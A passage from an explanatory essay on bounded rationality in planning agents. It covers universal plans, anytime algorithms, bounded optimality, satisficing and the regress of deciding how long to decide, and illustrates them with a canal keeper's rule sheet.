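Nilsson also considers what a robot should do if none of its conditions holds. He compares this to a planning program that hasn't finished its search, and suggests calling the planner to extend the list until some condition is true. The robot can keep the new rules and erase old ones if a record shows that it seldom uses them. The keeper could likewise adapt the sheet to the canal over time, adding a line after each visit from the engineer and crossing out lines for readings that have not come up in years.

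Ginsberg accepted that a "plan" action avoids having to store an answer for every situation, but he thought it turned a universal plan into a cache of earlier plans. He also pointed out that an agent can recognise situations where its stored plan is inadequate only if something marks them. An "otherwise" line marks every reading that isn't on the sheet, but it doesn't mark a listed reading when there is a diver below the sluice.

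Even a plan for a familiar task usually leaves something to decide later. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock describes planning to walk to the kitchen and make an espresso. He doesn't decide in advance whether to grind the beans before filling the boiler, or where to put his feet, since the cat may run in front of him. Pollock thinks this is good policy as well as a necessity, because a plan with fewer fixed details is less likely to conflict with whatever he wants to do next. On this view, an agent leaves some gaps in a plan on purpose and fills them when it has better information.

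### Searches that never end

An agent that starts to deliberate may not finish in time, or at all. Russell and Subramanian distinguish a computable response, which some program eventually returns, from a feasible one, which a program on the agent's machine returns when it is needed. A chess program that searched every line to the end would choose the best move, but it would run out of time long before it finished searching.

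Some questions are harder still, because no algorithm answers every instance of them. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a program could run it on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. An agent therefore can't rely on a general test to predict which of its own searches will end.

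Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this affects ordinary planning. An agent that reasons in standard logic can list the consequences of what it knows one by one. If a statement follows, the agent will eventually reach it, but if it doesn't, the search may go on forever. Suppose the keeper plans to lower the water tonight and take a boat through in the morning, and wants to be sure the plans don't conflict. If they do, the keeper will eventually discover it. If they don't, the keeper may never be able to confirm it, so a keeper who waits for confirmation may never lower the water.

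A time limit solves this if the agent has something to do when the time runs out. For example, the keeper could think until the water reaches a mark on the wall and then close the gates and call the engineer.

### Having an answer ready

Computer scientists call a procedure an anytime algorithm if it can be interrupted at any time and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. Chess programs often work this way, looking one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move found so far.

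Russell and Subramanian give an example with three methods of choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The agent must answer when a signal arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. It then gives the best answer it has finished, or gets nothing if it has none.

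If the agent runs the methods in order, the first answer is ready after 2 seconds and the second after 7. The third would take 14 seconds, so the agent never gets it. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding a default of quality 0.1 that takes no time.

| Program | Chance of a finished answer | Expected quality | With the default |
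|---|---|---|---|
| First method only | 80% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Second method only | 50% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Third method only | 30% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| All three in order | 80% | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Using only the second method is as good as running all three in order when the agent has no default, and clearly better when it has one, because the agent then doesn't need the first method to provide a fallback. Even a poor default can make it worthwhile to spend longer on a better answer.

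The best program depends on when the signal is likely to come. If the agent has no idea, it can run the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. Suppose a program designed for the real deadlines could have an answer after t seconds. One of the programs in the series has a time slot of at least t but less than 2t seconds, and finds an answer at least as good. That slot and all the earlier ones add up to less than 4t seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore has an equally good answer ready at every moment.

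### Good enough

An agent can also set an aspiration level, examine options one at a time, and take the first that reaches it. Simon (1953) described this method, which he later named satisficing, in an early draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so accepting $15,000 could mean missing a later offer of $25,000.

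A decision procedure can save a great deal of work by not examining every possibility. In the published version of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could go about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly winning line, he could analyse each of two positions by examining fewer than 100 sequences of moves.

Satisficing doesn't guarantee an answer, since there may be no acceptable option. Simon proposed that the agent lower its aspirations when good options are hard to find, or look for options it hadn't considered. He thought this would ensure a solution in the long run, but that may be too late. Suppose a house seller will accept $15,000 at first and lowers this minimum by $1,000 after each refusal, while the offers start at $14,000 and fall at the same rate. Every offer is then $1,000 too low, so the seller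 keeps refusing until the offers reach zero. A satisficer who needs an answer by a certain date also needs a default, such as taking the next offer after the end of June.

### The best program for the machine

Satisficing leaves open how high to set the aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian's answer is to judge the whole program by its results. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = the program l in L(M) for which V(l, M, E) is highest,

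where L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run and V(l, M, E) is the expected value of running l on M in the environments E. Perfect rationality instead requires the best function from observations to actions, whether or not any program could compute it in time.

One example is a machine that sorts letters by reading their addresses. It jams unless it sends each letter to a bin or rejects it before the next one arrives. Rejection is the default for letters it can't read in time. A slower reading method makes fewer mistakes but leaves more letters unread, so the best program balances accuracy against speed.

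By this standard, whether a procedure should cover every situation depends on what coverage costs. At a 1% chance, the keeper's best sheet is the one with the default. If every available default cost more than 500 and tailored rules were too expensive, the best sheet would have a gap.

A bounded-optimal program exists whenever the machine can run only finitely many programs, but finding it can be very hard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, but Russell and Subramanian do not say which. Their proofs cover only very simple agents, so bounded optimality is mainly a standard for designers, who can seldom show that they have met it.

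### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Pollock doubts that an agent in the real world should look for the best plan. He imagines an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose, for illustration, that delivery to the first office is worth 10, delivery to the second is worth 8, and recharging the battery is worth 5. Delivering to the first office is better than delivering to the second, but worse than delivering to the second and then recharging, which is worth 13. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15, and adding another errand to the rival plan could beat that. A robot that can adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value might never adopt one.

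Someone could object that the robot should compare plans for the rest of its existence, since no more errands could be added to them. Pollock replies, much as Ginsberg did, that there are far too many situations for any real agent to find the best such plan.

A decision procedure often doesn't need an answer for every situation. In one example, 300 blocks lie on a table, and each has an even chance of being greasy. Pressing a block's button costs $2. This always removes the block if it is dry, but works only one time in ten if it is greasy. Each block removed earns $100. You have 300 turns, and between turns you can pay $1 to look at the table. The blocks can be in 2⁶⁰⁰ different states, but people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. The first press on any block is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = $53, and a second press is worth less. Because the plan never involves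 looking, it needs no instructions for what to do afterward.

Pollock's alternative starts from the agent's master plan M, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent should make a change C whenever

EV(M with C) > EV(M),

where EV is expected value. A change can add several plans and remove others. If a robot truck that plans to buy petrol at one station discovers a cheaper one, it should replace the old plan, since adding the new one would send it to both. Unlike a satisficer, Pollock's agent accepts any plan that is better than doing nothing, and gives it up as soon as it finds a better one.

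A master plan gives no instructions for situations that the agent hasn't considered. Pollock's agent fills these gaps by planning further. His principle determines which changes to the plan are improvements, but not how long the agent should search for one, and he describes the planner as a loop that never ends. When the water is rising, the keeper has to act on the best plan found so far, and for an unlisted reading that may mean following the default rule.

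### Is a default an answer in name only?

A critic could say that a keeper who closes the gates on every unfamiliar night hasn't decided what to do about any of them. Under this default, the keeper responds the same way to a broken gauge, a fallen tree and a burst bank, and may not know which of these has happened.

A reason for an action can apply to a whole class of situations, though. If a keeper knows only that the reading is unlisted, the fact that closing the gates does less harm on average is a good reason to close them, and that could satisfy even the strong form of the demand. But this reason holds only while the keeper knows nothing more. A keeper who sees somebody in the chamber should stop following the default, because the average is no longer relevant.

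It is harder to judge a keeper who would have seen the person by looking for five seconds longer. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) discusses a similar case. Someone booking a hotel takes the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has three stars and breakfast. They pass up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up with a barely acceptable one. The method saves time and may be sensible, but the choice of room looks like a mistake.

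Many theorists, following Simon, call a choice rational if it came from a sensible method. Thorstad thinks this is too generous and cites a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Trusting quick answers may be a good policy overall, since checking them all would take too long, but 10 cents is still a bad answer.

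Thorstad solves this by judging the method and the choice separately. The keeper may have been right to have the default but wrong to close the gates that night. On this view, a default can be justified as part of a procedure without always giving a justified answer. Someone who judges a choice by the method behind it would say that a good default meets the strong form that night too.

### Deciding how long to decide

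*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) starts from a problem that Savage raised in 1967. To comply fully with expected utility theory, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. If the prize is £10, a guess is worth £1 and knowing the digit is worth £10, so the calculation is worth doing only if it costs less than £9. But the person may not know the cost, and then has to decide whether to find out, like the agency with the village well.

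Lipman builds a model that includes all these levels. It starts with the agent's possible actions, then adds ways of finding out which action is best, then ways of choosing among those, and so on. Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a set of options to which another round adds nothing, though in some cases only after infinitely many rounds. Every way of thinking further is already an option in that set, and the agent takes whichever option seems best. The levels are part of the economist's description of the agent, so the agent doesn't have to work through them.

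Thorstad objects that a description with infinitely many levels has little to do with the problems that people with limited minds face. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) points out that in daily life people stop at some finite point, and the question is what makes it rational to stop there. Satisficing doesn't answer this, because the agent can also deliberate about the aspiration level and the order in which to examine the options. Thorstad thinks people face only the first few levels, since they can't deliberate at the twelfth. Each level is a separate problem, and for some of them the best solution is to think no further.

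Russell and Subramanian argue that the difficulty disappears only when we consider the design of the whole program, which will make many decisions. If the designer builds in a time limit, the program doesn't have to decide how long to think, and the effort of choosing the limit can be made up over many decisions. Suppose working out a good time limit takes 20 units of effort and saves 0.1 units a night. A designer who does it once makes up the effort in 200 nights, while a keeper who worked it out afresh every night would lose 19.9 units each time.
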